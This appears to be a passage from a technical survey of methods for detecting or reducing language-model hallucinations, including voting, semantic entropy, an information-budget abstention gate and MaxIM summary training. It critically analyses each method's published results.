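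On a fourth set, Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense, voting seemed to cut the accuracy of three of the four models tested by more than 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. Voting can lower accuracy this much only if the model is wrong slightly more often than right on many questions. Majorities that narrow should often flip between batches of samples, but the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the team switched between two temperatures. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the team counted unclear answers.

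Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that voting fails because the models share errors. When the researchers gave different models random strings and asked for random-looking outputs, the outputs were still correlated, even though the task had no correct answer. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct.

The team tried to use these predictions to find correct answers that only a minority gave. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 80% wrongly say yes, and people on average expect 92% to say yes. "No" then gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the "surprisingly popular" method picks it. The method needs a minority that knows the answer and also knows that others don't. The models' answers didn't reliably include such a minority, and on BoolQ the method changed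 each model's accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points compared with an ordinary vote.

The ICML version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, contrasts these results with mathematics and programming, where people can check the answers. Checking can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary vote on the GSM8K maths problems doesn't check answers either. A better explanation seems to be that errors there scatter across many wrong answers. The yes-or-no format also put voting at a disadvantage, because each question has only one wrong answer and errors can't scatter. Voting might do better on open questions, such as a request for someone's birthday, where it could at least reveal that the model doesn't favour any one date.

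Using different models can help if their errors differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A vote among its own solutions was right 36.7% of the time, while choosing the solution that other models agreed with was right 56.7% of the time, the best possible result with those 12 solutions. But adding models can't remove errors they all share. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models, with up to 9 billion weights, sometimes reached confident agreement on false claims through discussion.

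### Abstaining when the sampled answers disagree

Disagreement among samples can also be a reason to give no answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple version of the method:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
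2. Use a language model to group answers that imply each other.
3. Take the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, as the probability of that meaning.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The resulting entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the meaning of an answer. If ten samples all mean the same thing, it is 0. If they split into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.85 bits, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 3.32 bits. The system abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit. The method groups different wordings of the same meaning together, so a long answer is not penalised just because it can be phrased in many ways.

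Semantic entropy is suited to detecting errors about arbitrary facts that a model hasn't stored. For instance, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement would have been a warning. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only this kind of error, which they call confabulation and define as arbitrary and incorrect.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks completely reliable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that ten samples were identical in about 12% of the cases where Llama 3 8B confabulated on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. Any semantic entropy threshold that catches those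 errors would also withhold every answer on which the samples agree.

The share of unanimous answers that are wrong matters more to a user, and it can be much higher. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that all samples agreed on were wrong. The paper gives two reasons why agreement is a poor guide to knowledge. A model can give one answer the same high probability whether it has seen a lot of text about the subject or very little, and the training text may differ from the real world.

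Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, as *HACK* (2025) found with Mistral models. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. At a temperature of 1, ten samples have about a 35% chance of all giving that wrong answer. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises this chance to about 88%. A developer who lowers the temperature to make answers more reliable may therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect.

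One proposed remedy is to train models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain, so that more errors show up as disagreement between answers. This could expose an error that leaves some probability for other answers, like the one with a probability of 90%. It is less likely to help with a misconception that most of the training text repeats, because the model may give it nearly all of the probability.

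### The information-budget gate

In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) propose a rule for abstaining based on how a model's answer changes when its evidence is reordered. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. The order of the passages shouldn't affect the answer, but it does. On 3,059 questions with 16 orderings each, they averaged the model's probabilities over the orderings. Compared with a typical single ordering, averaging shortened the code for a chosen answer by 0.15 bits with Qwen2-7B and 0.01 bits with Llama 3.1 8B.

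For the gate, the system records q, the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome, under each ordering. It then calculates two quantities in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits):

- The budget is the average of −ln q over the orderings, with each value capped at 6.
- The requirement is 0.95 ln(0.95/q*) + 0.05 ln(0.05/(1 − q*)), where q* is the lowest q, if the target error rate is 5%.

The system answers if the budget is at least as large as the requirement and abstains otherwise. The requirement is meant to measure how much information it would take to raise the model's probability from q* to 95%, and the budget is meant to measure how much is available.

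Chlon and colleagues tested the gate on 528 questions with a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained on similar questions. They used six orderings and fixed the rule in advance. The system abstained on 24.1% of the questions, and they reported a hallucination rate between 0.0% and 0.7%. Yet it answered only 80.5% of the rest correctly.

These figures are consistent because the paper uses different tests for hallucinations and wrong answers. An answer is a hallucination if it fails the yes-or-no check that the gate uses, and it is wrong if it is incorrect for the original task. Chlon and colleagues say the two "need not coincide". The system attempted about 400 questions and got about 78 wrong, but at most about three of those counted as hallucinations. A user who reads "0.7%" as the chance of a wrong answer would greatly underestimate that chance.

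A more basic problem with the formula is that the budget in this test grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The table applies the published formula to cases where every ordering gives the same probability.

| Probability of the correct outcome | Budget (nats) | Requirement (nats) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.18 | Answer |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.99 | Answer |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | Answer |
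| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 | Answer |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | Abstain |

The gate lets the model answer when it is 99% sure of the wrong outcome but makes it abstain when it is 99% sure of the right one. If the orderings agree, the gate allows an answer at every probability from about 0.15% to 98%. It does abstain when they disagree. For example, with five orderings at 90% and one at 10%, the budget is 0.47 nats and the requirement is 1.99. As published, the rule therefore mostly detects disagreement between orderings and, like semantic entropy, misses consistent errors.

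The paper's other results also conflict with the idea that a large budget makes an answer safe. In one experiment, Chlon and colleagues kept the number of passages at four and replaced up to three irrelevant ones with supporting ones. Hallucination fell by 17.6 percentage points, but the budget also fell, by 0.375 nats per supporting passage. An appendix table lists a budget of 2.95 nats for cases where the correct outcome had an average probability of 1.000, although the formula gives zero. The reported results may therefore come from a different calculation. Until somebody settles this, the audit is not good evidence for the rule as written.

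The gate also requires the correct outcome to calculate the budget. In the audit, this came from the benchmark's labels. For real use, Chlon and colleagues suggest a database, a set of software tests or another reliable verifier, and they exclude cases where none exists. But a system that can look up the right answer in a database doesn't need the model's answer, and a system with software tests can reject any draft that fails them. The published formula can instead release a failing draft. If the model had given that draft a 90% chance of passing in every ordering, the budget would be 2.30 nats, above the requirement of 0.02.

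### Summaries that a model learns to write

A model with limited memory may have to replace a long document or conversation with a summary. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model to write such summaries and update them as new text arrives. One natural reward is how well the summary helps another model, the critic, predict what will matter later, such as the answers to questions about the document. In terms of code length, this reward is the number of bits the summary saves when the critic encodes those answers.

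Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward can lead the model to invent details. Many different summaries would make the same answers easy to predict, and the reward doesn't require the summary to be true to the source. Suppose a user asks for quick dinner ideas and later turns out to want vegetarian recipes. A summary saying that the user is a lifelong vegetarian with two children would help predict the later request, even if the user had mentioned neither. Over many conversations, training could therefore teach the model to present plausible guesses as facts.

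Jeong and colleagues' remedy, MaxIM, adds a reward for consistency with the source. The critic measures how much more probable each token of the summary becomes given the previous summary and the new text. A claim that the text supports becomes more probable, while an invented one stays equally probable or becomes less so. They don't test whether the critic can reconstruct the source from the summary, because adding false sentences to true ones need not make the source harder to reconstruct.

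The researchers trained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different combinations of rewards. In one task, the model read scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. In the other, it kept notes on what a simulated user wanted. GPT-4.1 divided each final summary into claims and checked them against the source. The table shows the percentage of claims that GPT-4.1 judged invented or distorted.

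| Rewards | Papers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.50 | 11.04 |
| Task success only | 0.65 | 7.04 |
| Task success and prediction | 0.56 | 6.48 |
| Task success, prediction and consistency (MaxIM) | 1.06 | 4.27 |

In conversations, removing the consistency reward raised the share of false claims from 4.27% to 6.48%, which fits the argument. But for the papers, there were nearly twice as many false claims with the reward as without it. Adding the prediction reward to the task reward slightly reduced invention in both settings. Jeong and colleagues never trained a model on the prediction reward alone, so they didn't test for the failure they predicted.

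The full method also produced much longer lists of claims. Its notes on conversations contained about 40 supported claims on average, compared with 22 without the consistency reward. These averages imply roughly 1.9 false claims per set of notes with the reward and 1.6 without it. A smaller share of the claims was false with the reward, but the total number of false claims was about the same.

The extra supported claims were still useful. On questions about the papers, the full method scored 66.4%, compared with 51.5% without the consistency reward. A right answer earned one point, "insufficient information" earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a third of a point, so random guessing among the four options gained nothing on average.

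### Comparisons with a plain confidence threshold

The simplest rule for abstaining is to answer only when the model's probability for its answer is above a fixed threshold, such as 80%. Guo and Li proved that, for arbitrary facts, a threshold can reduce confabulation only by increasing refusals. But this rule needs only one answer and no verifier, so a rule that takes more compute should have to perform better to justify its use.

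The most relevant comparison of rules for choosing or withholding answers is between semantic entropy and confidence measures based on token probabilities, which a plain threshold would use. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better, and that abstaining on high-entropy questions raised accuracy on the rest. Consistent errors remain a problem, because a model can be confident in them by either measure.

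Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared voting with choosing the sample in which the model stated the highest confidence. On BoolQ, the two methods were within 6 points of each other for every model. Both methods always gave an answer, so the comparison didn't test a threshold for abstaining, and neither did the studies of temperature.

Chlon and colleagues distinguish their gate from a confidence threshold but didn't test it against one. A fair comparison would have to use the probability of the model's own answer, because the gate's budget already relies on the correct label. Jeong and colleagues let the model choose "insufficient information" when it answered from a summary, but they didn't compare its choices with a cutoff on its probabilities.
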